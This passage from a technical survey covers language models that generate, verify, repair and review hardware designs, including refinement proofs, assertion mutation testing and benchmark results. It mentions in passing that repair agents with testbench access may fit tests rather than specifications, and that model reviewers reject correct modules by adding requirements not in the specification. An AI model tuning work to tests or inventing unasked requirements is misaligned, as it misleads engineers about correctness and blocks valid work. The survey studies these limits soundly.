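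Differences like these can also be turned into a question an engineer can answer quickly. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) generate ten designs, simulate them on the same tests and group those whose outputs match. They then find the first test on which the two leading groups differ and ask an engineer which behaviour is right. For the queue, that test would fill it, then read from it and write to it at the same time, and the engineer would decide whether "full" should turn off.

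To evaluate this, they had a model damage good specifications by adding contradictions, removing details or making the wording vague. These are the shares of correct designs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Method | Single modules | Multi-module designs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact specification | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| Damaged specification | 39.2% | 34.2% |
| Model edits the text, with an engineer's guidance | 44.0% | 23.6% |
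| Leading group of designs | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Leading group, after an engineer's answer | 47.7% | 49.8% |

For single modules, the engineer's answer recovers only a small part of the score lost when the specification was damaged. The multi-module figures overstate how much the answer helps. Damaging those specifications hardly lowered the score, and the final 49.8% is well above the score for intact ones, so much of the gain must come from choosing the best of ten designs.

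Having the model edit the specification helped with contradictions in short texts, where the engineer only had to say which of two statements was right. When a detail was missing, the edits made results worse because the model had no information about what belonged there. In longer specifications, the model often changed sentences that had been fine.

Engineers can also compare formal translations directly. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test on 64 requirements for dialysis. A model translated each requirement five times, and a solver found differences in meaning among the translations of 12 requirements. After a round of clarification, all five translations agreed for every requirement. The clarified text produces consistent translations, but someone who knows dialysis still has to check whether they have the right meaning.

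Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a request is clear than disagreement is that it is ambiguous. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a program to copy a file from one path to another, meaning a copy within the remote machine. All six instead copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one, possibly because the standard copy command does that by default. Comparing the six programs would not have revealed the ambiguity.

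### Adding the missing rules before generation

In Tan and colleagues' method, Layered Formal Guidance, a model fills gaps in the specification before it writes any code. It drafts assertions from the specification, translates them into plain sentences and adds these to the prompt. For a divider, the added sentences require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor and cover cases such as a dividend smaller than the divisor.

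The language model then generates designs from the longer text, and a model checker tests each one against the assertions. If a check fails, the language model uses the counterexample to identify whether the design, the specification or the assertion is at fault, and revises the one it identifies. With the divider, it had interpreted a sentence about matching bit widths too literally and cut an intermediate value down to eight bits. After the counterexample, it clarified the sentence and kept the full value.

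On the five hard tasks mentioned earlier, the ten designs for each task had shown four to nine different behaviours. With the added sentences, the number fell to one to three, and at least five designs per task passed the official check. After one round of corrections, all ten designs for each task behaved alike and passed.

The gains on larger sets of tasks were substantial but left many failures. Averaged over five models, the shares of correct designs were:

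| Tasks | Original specification | With added rules | With rules and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from a floating-point unit | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| 38 from the OR1200 processor | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| 76 from CVDP | 39% | 47% | 50% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, reached 43%, 63% and 76%. Counterexamples helped more once the rules were in the prompt. On the processor tasks, they raised DeepSeek-V4's score from 12% to 18% without the rules and from 29% to 40% with them.

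No one consults the customer during this process. On the five hard tasks, the model's guesses evidently matched the behaviour the benchmark required, perhaps because dividers and similar circuits follow well-known conventions. For a circuit with unusual requirements, ten designs could just as easily share the same wrong behaviour.

### Asking the user to confirm

Councilman and colleagues' solution is a formal language that looks almost like English. A request to move a file is written `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The word "remote" shows which machine each path is on, and a user can check this without knowing how to program. The language also leaves out technical details that users might approve without understanding. For example, users write "numpy" and the system looks up the package's real name, which varies between operating systems.

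On 21 tasks, the checker verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. It can also list what a program assumes or does beyond the request, such as installing extra software. Councilman and colleagues did not build the step that turns a user's prose into the formal language, although they expect that language models can do this.

Circuits are harder to describe this way, because their rules depend on timing. Li and colleagues keep each clause of their contracts short and label it with the requirement it came from, so that an engineer can compare the two. *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs an engineer's approval before it changes any hardware code. Its contract consists of a C or C++ model of the new behaviour plus rules about inputs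 and timing. Before the review, the system tests the model and checks that the contract's assumptions allow every input that can occur and no others.

### When the documents and the design disagree

A written specification can also be wrong about a trusted design. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Verify the Verifier* while looking for bugs that pass all of a project's tests. They inserted 564 bugs into four OpenTitan blocks, and 241 passed every test they ran. After they removed duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and some they couldn't process, 68 remained.

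For each bug, Claude Opus 5.5 received the documentation and a record of every signal during the passing tests, but not the code. It searched for behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation. In a second step, it wrote assertions about that behaviour, using an excerpt of the code for signal names and conditions, and a formal tool checked them. The model identified the effect of 55 of the 68 bugs, and its assertions confirmed 41. When it had only the documentation and the signal declarations, its assertions caught 11.

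An assertion qualified if it failed on the buggy design, the tool proved it on the original, and its trigger could occur. Of the 167 assertions that reached formal checking, 71 qualified. Another 86 were false positives, which failed on the original design too, and the remaining ten were undecided, vacuous or true of both designs.

Most of the false positives correctly translated a documented requirement that the original design did not implement. According to the pattern generator's documentation, disabling a channel "is equivalent to an FSM reset" and returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but in the design, a channel that software disables partway through a pattern stays active. This discrepancy accounts for all 31 false positives in that block. In the block that controls a serial connection, however, the model caused most of the false positives by mistakenly setting tighter time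 limits than the design meets.

The researchers also ran the first step on the four original designs with no bugs inserted. The model reported nine anomalies, all real contradictions between the documentation and the code.

"False positive" here only means that the assertion conflicts with the original design. Which one is wrong depends on what people relied on. If the documentation is out of date, the sentence needs correcting. But if a programmer has written software that expects a disabled channel to go quiet, the design has a bug that a public project's mature tests missed. Müller and colleagues' documents for the same block contain the same sentence about disabling. If the version of the design they tested also doesn't follow it, a model would have lowered its pass rate by translating the sentence correctly.

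Contradictions in the documents also hide other problems. In the 13 cases where the model missed the inserted bug, its report focused on one of these existing discrepancies instead. An ordinary project also has no bug-free original that engineers can use to sort the assertions automatically, so an engineer has to judge every one that fails.

### Testing whether the rules are complete

Even if every assertion is right, there may be too few of them. Suppose an engineer has proved rules for the queue's count, "full" and "empty", and then deletes the line that stores each new word:

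```verilog
mem[wr_ptr] <= data_in;
```

The queue now returns whatever happens to be in its memory, but it still satisfies every rule because none of them is about the data. The missing rule is that words come out unchanged and in the order they went in.

This is mutation testing again, applied to assertions instead of testbenches. Zheng and colleagues distinguish it from weaker measures. A syntax check shows only that a tool can run an assertion, and a proof shows that the assertion agrees with the design. Coverage shows how much of the design the assertions touch, but *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that assertions with good coverage may still check only shallow properties.

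Results vary widely. In *AssertGen* (2025), generated assertions caught 31% of the faults planted in a controller for a common serial bus, while two earlier methods caught less than 2%. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) reports effective rates of 90% to 100% for six of seven designs. In the seventh, a memory controller, some timing faults take longer to appear than the period a formal tool can feasibly search.

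Faults that no assertion catches can help show which assertions are missing. *AssertCoder* (2025) describes a system that shows these faults to the model, asks for new assertions, and discards any that catch no faults. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax-Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage-Guided Verification* (2026) describes matching assertions to statements in the specification to find statements that have no assertion. Neither approach will find a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the design. For example, if the customer needed a warning output for a nearly full queue and no one wrote that down, the first approach has no code in which to introduce a fault, and the second has no statement to check for a matching assertion.

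An uncaught fault may also be harmless. Suppose the fault changes `!full` to `!full || read` throughout the repaired queue, and the engineer has written neither of the two assertions about a full queue. The change then breaks no rule. The engineer has to find out whether the customer cares what happens to a write that arrives while the full queue is being read, and if so, add the matching assertion.

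## Generators that produce a proof along with the design

The methods described so far try to prove a design correct after it has been written. A design can also be derived from its formal specification in small steps, with a proof that each step preserves the specification. The finished code then meets the specification, and engineers call the design correct by construction.

This method, called stepwise refinement, dates from the 1970s. Hardware engineers have rarely used it because each derivation takes a lot of expert work. Li and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, give most of that work to a language model.

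### How refinement works

One version of a design refines another if the earlier version permits everything the later one can do. Each step can therefore remove options but never add any. Writing ⊑ for "is refined by", a derivation is a chain:

specification ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ code

Suppose a specification of the four-word queue allows a full queue to either refuse or accept a write that arrives at the same time as a read. A version that always refuses the write and one that always accepts it both refine this specification, but a version that sometimes loses a stored word does not.

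Li and colleagues write their formal contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The main part of a contract is usually a condition that must hold at every tick, because a circuit, unlike most programs, never finishes. The contract can also specify the circuit's starting state, the values it may change and the assumed behavior of its surroundings.

The system has 26 core laws for turning a piece of specification into something closer to code. Each law has a blank for a design decision, a set of conditions and a fixed transformation. The language model fills in the blank, and Dafny tries to prove the conditions. If the proof succeeds, a separate program, the refinement engine, applies the transformation. The model never edits the design directly, so a bad proposal can't put an error into the code. If the engine reaches a dead end, it returns to an earlier version and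 tries another choice.

### Deriving a circuit for the greatest common divisor

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that computes the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive numbers. Two 8-bit registers, `a` and `b`, start with the numbers a₀ and b₀. The contract requires that at every tick

gcd(a, b) = gcd(a₀, b₀)

Once the registers are equal, they hold the answer, because the gcd of a number and itself is that number. The contract leaves the choice of algorithm open. The derivation then goes as follows:

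1. The model decides to build a single process instead of several parallel ones. It also proposes an invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every tick, and here the contract's own condition will do. Dafny proves that the invariant holds at the start and implies the contract. What remains is to design one tick that preserves it, which is induction with k = 1.
2. The engine applies every law that needs no decision. It soon stops, because the invariant doesn't determine the next value of either register.
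3. The model proposes three cases: `a` is larger, `b` is larger, or they are equal. Dafny proves that these cover every possibility.
4. For the first case, the model proposes that the sum a + b must fall at each tick and that `a` should become a − b. Dafny proves that this lowers the sum and leaves the gcd unchanged, and the engine writes the assignment.
5. The second case works the same way with the registers exchanged. In the third, nothing needs to change.

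In Verilog, the result comes to

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (a > b)      a <= a - b;
  else if (b > a) b <= b - a;
```

Starting from 12 and 18, the registers hold 12 and 6 after one tick and 6 and 6 after two.

Li and colleagues also describe how the engine recovers from a wrong step. If the model requires the sum to fall before it has split the design into cases, Dafny finds a counterexample, because when the registers are equal, no change can lower the sum and keep the gcd the same. The engine then backtracks, and the model splits the cases first.

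The rule about the sum is separate from the contract. To keep the example short, Li and colleagues omitted from the contract the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, and they use the falling sum to prove that property separately. Without the sum rule, the system could derive a useless circuit that never changes either register, and every step would still have a valid proof.

A rule-based program translates the finished derivation into SystemVerilog, Verilog or VHDL and records which decision produced each line. A reviewer can use this record and the labels on the contract's clauses to trace a line of code back to the requirement that led to it.

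### Scores, costs and limits

Li and colleagues tested the system on their 210 sound benchmark problems. None of the methods in this table could use the official testbenches while generating designs. The token counts also include the 26 faulty problems.

| Method | Passed, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Passed, Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens in millions (Flash / Argon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 198 | 200 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
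| MAGE, with its own tests | 203 | 202 | 7.9 / 4.4 |
| Refinement | 202 | 201 | 4.8 / 2.6 |

Refinement used about 6 times as many tokens as a single call with Flash and about 13 times as many with Argon, but only about 60% as many as MAGE. The Dafny proofs took only 4% of the combined model and solver time with Flash and 13% with Argon.

The scores are no better than those of ordinary generation, even though every design the system produced provably meets its contract. Two failures occurred because the system doesn't support level-sensitive storage, which can change while a signal is on instead of only at a tick. Some of the others probably came from contracts that differed from the behaviour the tests checked for. When Li and colleagues added the behaviour required by the reference designs and testbenches to the prompts, the scores rose to 205 and 204, and the number of contradictory problems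 passed rose from none to six of nine. The system had not departed from its contracts to pass tests, but once the prompts included the tests' requirements, it proved designs correct against those instead.

A single call already solves about 95% of these problems, so they are too easy to show how much refinement helps. The main benefit of refinement is that any remaining error should come from the contract or one of the tools, whereas ordinary generated code can have an error on any line. This saves work only if engineers find mistakes more easily in contracts than in code, which pass rates don't measure.

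The system is also limited to one clock per module, so engineers must split a design with several clocks into single-clock parts. It doesn't yet optimize circuits for size, speed or power use. An engineer must still confirm the contract, as with any formal specification.

### CktFormalizer: types first, proofs sometimes

Xiong and colleagues built CktFormalizer around CktLean, the Lean-based hardware language described earlier. Lean's type checker catches mismatched bit widths and makes sure that every choice covers all possible cases. It also rejects a signal defined directly in terms of itself, so any feedback has to go through a register.

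These checks run on every design, but they cover only its structure, so a circuit that subtracts where it should add can still have valid types. On VerilogEval, 99.4% of the designs compiled and 83.3% passed simulation.

Lean can also prove things about a circuit's behaviour. CktLean treats a signal as a function from the tick number to a value, so a model can state that two circuits are equivalent as a theorem:

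for every input x and tick t, if H(x, t) holds, then original(x, t) = revised(x, t)

H stands for the assumptions, such as those about reset. If Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, accepts a proof of this statement, the two circuits give the same outputs at every tick where the assumptions hold.

Xiong and colleagues tried such proofs in a separate experiment on 30 VerilogEval problems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 when it had to write everything in one attempt, and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to be proved. With that feedback, 22 of the 30 designs matched the benchmark's reference designs in an equivalence check, so at least three correct designs had no finished proof.

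The model wrote the formal specification as well as the circuit and the proof, so if it misread the requirements, the specification and the circuit can contain the same mistake and the proof won't reveal it. The same problem can arise when a model writes its own tests. In the extreme case, the specification is just a copy of the circuit, and the proof shows only that the circuit matches itself.

### Veritas: logical clauses instead of Verilog

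Basu Roy, Knechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, trained a small language model to write logical clauses, which fixed software then converts to Verilog. Each clause rules out one wrong combination of values. For an exclusive-or gate, whose output y is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, the clauses are

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬y) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ ¬y) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ y) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ y)

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The first clause excludes the case where all three are 1. In practice, the model mostly writes a shorter equivalent, y ↔ ¬(a ↔ b), with one formula per gate. For a 5-bit adder, the clauses take about three times as many tokens.

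Only the conversion is correct by construction, although Basu Roy and colleagues apply the term to the result and say it needs no separate verification. If the model reversed y in every clause above, the clauses would describe a gate that outputs 1 when a and b are equal, and the software would convert that gate just as accurately. No step compares the clauses with a separate statement of what the customer wants. Since each formula describes one gate, the model is in effect writing a netlist in another notation.

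Models do get such clauses wrong. GPT-4 was right in six of 20 requests for the clauses of simple gates. The specially trained model got all of them right, and it also produced correct 4-bit adders, subtractors and other small circuits. But Basu Roy and colleagues confirmed this by comparing its output with reference designs, the kind of check the method was meant to make unnecessary. The largest example is a 4-bit arithmetic unit with no registers, which they assembled from separately generated parts.

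### QiMeng: accuracy that approaches 100%

The most ambitious results come from QiMeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences project. Zhang and colleagues write that the accuracy of its design method "asymptotically converges to 100%" as the number of samples grows. The project has produced two processors with this method, but neither used QiMeng's language model.

Cheng and colleagues generated the first processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs, which they could get from a simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set. For each output bit, their program starts by guessing that the bit is constant. If sampled examples show both 0 and 1, it picks an input bit and makes a separate guess for each value of that bit. For example, suppose the output should be "a or b" and the program picks a. When a is 1, the output is always 1, so no further split is needed. When a is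 0, the output depends on b, so the program splits again on b. The program also merges two parts of the circuit if they agree on every sampled input, which keeps the circuit from growing too large.

Merging two parts introduces an error if they differ on even one rare input. Cheng and colleagues sampled at most a million inputs per part. If two parts agree on a million random inputs, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident only that they differ on fewer than about three in every million possible inputs.

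They also prove a theorem about this. The chance that the merging error exceeds δ is at most

T / (Kδ)

where T is the number of rounds of merging and K is the number of samples. For a single round with a million samples and an error of one in a trillion, this comes to a million. Since no probability is greater than 1, the theorem gives no information about errors that small. The bound does approach zero as K grows, and this is what "converges" refers to. But the processor has 1,798 input bits and therefore about 10^541 possible inputs, so sampling will never come close to covering them all.

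The practical tests were still substantial, since the manufactured chip booted Linux and ran two standard sets of benchmark programs. These runs rule out many serious errors, but the Pentium with the faulty divider also ran operating systems and benchmarks. The team also had a hand-designed processor whose registers behave in the same way, and proving the two processors equivalent would be much stronger evidence of correctness than any of these runs.

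The second processor needs even higher accuracy. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs several instructions at once by predicting values that earlier instructions haven't produced yet. Processors that make predictions usually check them afterwards and undo any work based on a wrong one. In this design, a wrong prediction makes the result wrong, so every prediction must be right. The predictor is trained to make no prediction when a value looks unpredictable, which only slows the processor. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues cite their earlier work as proof that the predictor can be 100% precise, but the theorems in the 2023 paper don't establish this for any finite number of samples. The second processor has also run Linux and standard benchmarks on an FPGA.

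### What engineers still have to trust

| System | What it guarantees | What engineers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The design meets its contract | The laws and the engine that applies them, Dafny and its solver, the translator to RTL, the contract |
| Xiong and colleagues | Widths and cases are consistent; where a proof exists, the circuit matches its formal specification | Lean, the translator to SystemVerilog, the formal specification |
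| Basu Roy and colleagues | The Verilog matches the clauses | The conversion software, the clauses |
| Cheng and colleagues | The circuit is right on the given examples | The examples, and that untested inputs behave like the sampled ones |

The 26 core laws matter most in the refinement system, because a mistake in one could affect every design that uses it. Li and colleagues derive these laws from established theory. They also provide 11 compositional laws, which combine common sequences of steps. Without the compositional laws, derivations took 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much solver time. These laws follow from the core laws, so engineers can use them without having to trust anything new.

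Dafny relies on a solver called Z3, and an error in Z3 could make Dafny accept a false proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built programs that check a solver's certificates, and proved these checkers correct. For the software packages tested, this removed the need to trust Z3 in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A similar checker could presumably do the same for Dafny.

Translators can also introduce errors. CktLean extends an earlier language called Sparkle, whose compiler could get a signal's width wrong and reduce a group of bits to a single bit. A circuit that passed every check in Lean could therefore be translated into incorrect SystemVerilog. Xiong and colleagues fixed the problems they found, but have not proved that their own translator preserves a circuit's behaviour. Simulating the translated code, as both teams did, catches some of these errors.

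A proof about the translator could settle that question once for all designs, but the contract differs for every design, so someone has to examine each one.

### Whole chips

Li and colleagues' results come from short exercises, which are far smaller than whole chips. Their laws do allow the model to divide a design into processes and refine each one separately. Each process's guarantees become assumptions for its neighbours. For the queue, the block that sends requests might guarantee never to write when "full" is on, and the queue's derivation could then assume this. To avoid reasoning about the whole design at once, Zheng and colleagues' system also divides designs in this way and has a model write the rules for the connections.

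Dafny may be a weak point on larger designs. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) compares it with the proof assistant Rocq on a program that interprets 47 processor instructions. An agent using Rocq finished the program and its proofs within 30 minutes, while one using Dafny did not. Rocq displays what remains to be proved, but when Dafny's solver timed out, the agent learned little about what to fix. This was only one comparison, and it tested software, not a chip design. Refinement should also make timeouts less common, because it gives Dafny many small problems to solve instead of a few large ones.

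Proofs about whole processors already exist. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a Rocq proof that a multi-core processor, which reorders instructions to save time, obeys a simpler model that runs them in order. AI agents wrote most of the proof, but the researchers planned each task with them and decided what to prove. The proof holds for any number of cores and any width of data, so it avoids the state explosion that makes many automatic tools fail. The agents also found that the processor's specification allowed behaviour that the simpler model forbids, and they proposed a correct fix.

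*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that went from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture. In five weeks, Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that wrote all the RTL. Lean's kernel checked the mathematical proofs, and a solver checked equivalence at the final step towards silicon. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey spent his time on what they should state and on design decisions. This is the best evidence so far that one person can direct agents to build a whole processor with machine-checked proofs, although the proofs cover separate steps between application code and silicon.

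Processors are a favourable case because an instruction set already has a detailed public definition. A display controller or a company's own sensor chip usually has only a prose document, so somebody would have to write and review a contract covering all of it. Most large chips also use several clocks, but Li and colleagues' method and Xiong and colleagues' formal model each handle only one. Even if every module came with a proof, engineers would still need the separate clock-crossing checks described earlier.

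## Automatic repair and review by models

When a design fails a check, engineers can describe the failure to a language model and have it revise the design. In this repair loop, a tool decides whether the design is good enough. Some engineers also ask models to review code before any tool has run it, which relies on the model's own judgement.

### From compiler errors to waveforms

A model's ability to repair a design depends a good deal on what the tool reports. A compiler usually identifies the line that breaks the language's rules. A simulator gives the tick at which an output went wrong, with the actual and expected values, and a solver gives an input sequence that makes the design break a rule.

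RTLFixer, which Tsai, Liu and Ren published in 2023, worked only on compile errors. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024), GPT-4 writes the code, and the system gives the model the compiler's error log and human-written advice on similar errors. This repeats until the code compiles.

A wrong output is harder to repair, because the mistake may have taken effect many ticks earlier and in another part of the code. In *VerilogCoder* (2024), Ho, Ren and Khailany gave their agent a tool that works backwards from the output. It finds the code that assigns the signal with the wrong value, collects the signals used by that code, and repeats this for a set number of levels. The agent receives the relevant code and a waveform, which is a table of the signals' values over time.

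Suppose a test writes one word to the unrepaired `queue4`, then reads and writes in the same tick. The simulator reports that "empty" is on when it should be off. Tracing the error back leads first to `count`, which is 0, and then to the two lines that assign it. The waveform shows that `write` and `read` were both on in the previous tick. A model given both lines has a good chance of detecting that the second overrides the first.

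Later systems give the model access to more signal data. Liu and Yu (2026), in *VeriTrace*, point out that MAGE shows its model only the inputs and outputs at the first mismatch, and that VerilogCoder's waveforms are tied to that moment. Their agent can request any signal over any period, inspect the result and make further requests.

*SeqFeed* (Du, Niu et al., 2026) gives an example of such a search. A circuit that adds up a stream of numbers receives 5 and 10 and returns 20 instead of 15. The agent finds that the output is the running sum plus the current input, and that both were 10 at that tick. The sum should have been 5, so the error happened earlier. The agent looks up what controls the sum and finds that the sum grows whenever an input is valid, even if the circuit hasn't accepted that input yet. Changing this one condition fixes the design.

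Du and colleagues tested these tools on 256 designs with three models, each with and without extended reasoning. Compared with agents that saw only the simulator's error messages, the tools increased the share of passing designs by 9 to 18 percentage points.

### Limiting what a repair can change

A model that rewrites a whole file to fix one line may break something that worked. VERI-SURE, the system that Liu and colleagues built, therefore restricts where the model can edit. It divides the code into blocks and links block A to block B if A reads a signal that B writes:

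R(A) ∩ W(B) ≠ ∅

R(A) is the set of signals that A reads, and W(B) is the set that B writes. Starting from the wrong outputs, the system follows these links backwards for a few steps, and the model may edit only the blocks it reaches. The system also checks whether the outputs match when shifted by a tick or so, which would point to a timing error. A patch changed 7.9 lines on average, compared with 68.8 when the model regenerated the whole file.

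The system keeps a patch only if the first mismatch comes later, or comes at the same time with fewer mismatches in total. It stops when the design passes or after ten rounds.

GPT-5.2 alone solved 76.6% of 209 problems. Giving it the simulator's log raised the rate to only 78.0%, while the full system reached 93.3%. Without the tracing and the limits on edits, the system reached 82.3%. The agents could see the official testbench, so some of their repairs may fit the tests better than the specification.

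VERI-SURE also uses a solver to find counterexamples, but treats them only as hints because a model wrote the rules that the solver checks. Without the formal checks, the score on the hardest problems fell from 85.1% to 73.1%.

### ChipArc's acceptance rule

In ChipArc, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues have a fixed program, the controller, decide whether to accept a revision. The model proposes changes, but it can't declare a design finished or affect how the controller scores it.

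The controller ranks designs by their test results. On CVDP, it ranks them first by how far they get. A design that doesn't compile ranks below one that compiles but fails a test, and a design that passes everything ranks highest. The controller breaks ties by the number of tests passed, then by finer measures such as the number of mismatches.

Let cₜ be the design the controller currently holds, c′ the model's proposal and r the rank. Then

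cₜ₊₁ = c′ if r(c′) > r(cₜ), and cₜ₊₁ = cₜ otherwise.

At each step the rank either rises or stays the same, so

r(c₀) ≤ r(c₁) ≤ r(c₂) ≤ …

This holds no matter how bad the model's proposals are. The controller also records every decision, so an engineer can check that it followed the rule. An audit program by Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues replayed 866 decisions to accept a proposal and found no violations.

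The rule can't guarantee a correct design, because r depends only on the tests. If the test consists of four writes followed by four reads, the faulty `queue4` gets the highest rank on its first run, and the loop stops without attempting a repair. Even if the loop continued, a correct queue could not replace the faulty one, because its rank would be no higher. Wrong designs could have passed ChipArc in this way.

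A rule that requires improvement at every step can also block a useful change. Suppose an output should be on for one tick in every hundred. A circuit that never turns it on is wrong for one tick, while a circuit that turns it on one tick late is wrong for two. Ranking by mismatches therefore puts the late circuit lower, even though it may need only one small edit to work.

ChipArc has two ways around such dead ends. The model can sometimes continue from a rejected design for up to six rounds, but the result replaces the accepted design only if it is better. If an attempt on CVDP makes no progress for ten rounds, or reaches 18 rounds or $11 in model costs, the system starts again with up to five new designs. If the new attempt also fails, the system marks the task as failed and returns the best design it accepted.

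### ChipArc, ACE-RTL and MAGE with the same model

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues compared ChipArc with two systems that search in different ways. MAGE generates 20 varied designs and edits the best one. In ACE-RTL, one role writes and repairs the code, another analyses the simulation results, and a third carries the lessons into later rounds. On CVDP, ACE-RTL always continues from its latest design, even if the previous one was better.

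All three used Kimi K3. The figures are averages over three runs:

| System | CVDP tasks passed (of 92) | ChipBench tasks passed (of 43) | Test runs on CVDP | Model cost on CVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipArc | 88.7 | 38.3 | 469 | $106 |
| ACE-RTL, modified | 83.3 | 34.3 | 416 | $126 |
| MAGE | 80.7 | 27.0 | 1,164 | $116 |

ChipArc did better than ACE-RTL on ten CVDP tasks and worse on one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues tested a modified version of ACE-RTL. They replaced its model, which was trained specially for hardware code, with Kimi K3, and ran one search at a time instead of five in parallel. They acknowledge that the published version may do better.

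The acceptance rule probably explains only part of ChipArc's lead. Without the fresh start, ChipArc averaged 85.0 tasks, ahead of ACE-RTL by less than two. ChipArc also shares records of earlier repairs between tasks. In a separate test on 33 failed designs, these records raised the average number repaired from 27.7 to 31.0. The model cited records of unsuccessful attempts more often than those of successful ones.

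With the cheaper DeepSeek V3.2, ChipArc still passed about four more ChipBench tasks than ACE-RTL, but its model costs were more than four times as high.

### A better check under the same rule

The rule works with any check that can rank designs. For the encryption circuit described earlier, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues added a bounded formal check and tools that measure size and speed. The controller accepted a revision only if it passed every check and improved the combined measure of size and speed. The final circuit took up 68% less area than the model's first version, though the first version was far from what an expert would build.

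The formal check covered every permitted input sequence up to a fixed length, set at twice the longest measured job plus eight ticks. An inconclusive solver result counted as a failure. The check found the start pulse that the circuit ignored, which the benchmark's tests and 24 others had missed. The circuit's simulation-based rank had given the controller no basis for rejecting it.

The check also compared each revision's results with those of the model's first version, so it would miss any calculation error carried over from that version.

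### Designs that stay stuck

VeriRefine, a system by Kong and colleagues, classifies each failure as a misreading of the specification or a coding mistake, and sends it back to the stage that caused it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, two rounds of this raised the number of designs that passed from 41 to 47 out of 50 on RTLLM, and from 143 to 153 out of 156 on VerilogEval.

Kong and colleagues attribute three of the six remaining failures to contradictions between the specification and the testbench, and one to an ambiguous specification. The other two designs, a branch predictor (which guesses which way a program will jump) and a control circuit with several states, failed with nearly the same mismatches in every round. They conclude that the model kept misreading the required logic in the same way and that more rounds alone would not help.

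That may be too pessimistic, at least for the control circuit. Liu and Yu's agent solved it in all three runs with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some of the difference may come from the extra rounds they allowed, ten instead of two. When the agent could not freely choose signals and ticks, it succeeded in one run of three. With that choice, successes on two other state machines rose from zero and one in three runs to three each. For one of these, the average number of tokens fell from about 620,000 to 110,000. Without the choice, the agent rewrote the whole module after several failed attempts.

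Du and colleagues saw this kind of trial and error on a larger scale. With one of their models, agents that had only error messages got nearly all their passes within the first 100,000 tokens. Another 679,000 tokens added about seven percentage points to the pass rate.

Starting a new design often works better than continuing to repair a failed one. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues took 18 cases in which ChipArc's first attempt had failed and tried both approaches on each, with the same additional budget. Starting again solved 12 cases, while continuing with the old design solved five. Where only the fresh start worked, the new design had little in common with the old one. ChipArc also failed a stopwatch task in all three main runs, although ACE-RTL passed it every time. ChipArc solved the task in two out of three runs when it started from a different design.

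Starting over or using a better waveform can't supply a requirement that the specification leaves out. Of VERI-SURE's 13 genuine failures, ten involved timing. In most of these, the system had found the right part of the code but ran out of rounds, usually because the description didn't fully specify the circuit's behavior. If several fresh designs fail with the same mismatches, an engineer should probably reread the specification and the test before trying more repairs.

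### Models as reviewers

A model can review a module without a testbench or a simulator, so review takes little setup. In *RTLReviewBench* (November 2026), Yasir Mahmud tested how reliable such reviews are. He collected 114 pairs of short modules. The modules in each pair have the same specification, but only one passes the official test. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the modules, and has to say whether the module is correct.

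Qwen2.5-Coder models made the mistakes in 97 of the faulty modules, and engineers planted the faults in the other 17. Mahmud left out the six designs mentioned earlier that fail their tests despite being correct. If he had kept them, they would have accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers seemed to miss.

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They differed much more in how often they rejected correct ones, from 2% to 59%. Over all 12 models, there were 325 rejections of correct modules and 59 missed bugs. Here are six of the models. The last column is a calculation from Mahmud's rates and assumes that one module in ten is faulty:

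| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |

GPT-4.1 finds nearly every bug, but mainly because it rejects most of the modules it reviews. Five in six of its warnings would be false alarms, and an engineer checking them all would soon stop reading them. Even a good reviewer gives mostly false alarms when bugs are rare. If one module in a hundred is faulty, only about 36% of Claude Haiku 5.5's warnings are correct.

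The models rejected correct code because they misapplied Verilog's rules, added timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification, or treated legal but less common ways of writing code as errors. All 12 models correctly rejected one module that had passed the official test but disagreed with a table in its specification.

These results may overstate how well models review designs, because the longest module has 134 lines and most of the problems come from VerilogEval, whose answers the models may have seen in training. On the other hand, the 12 models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which might do better.

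### Real bugs and planted bugs

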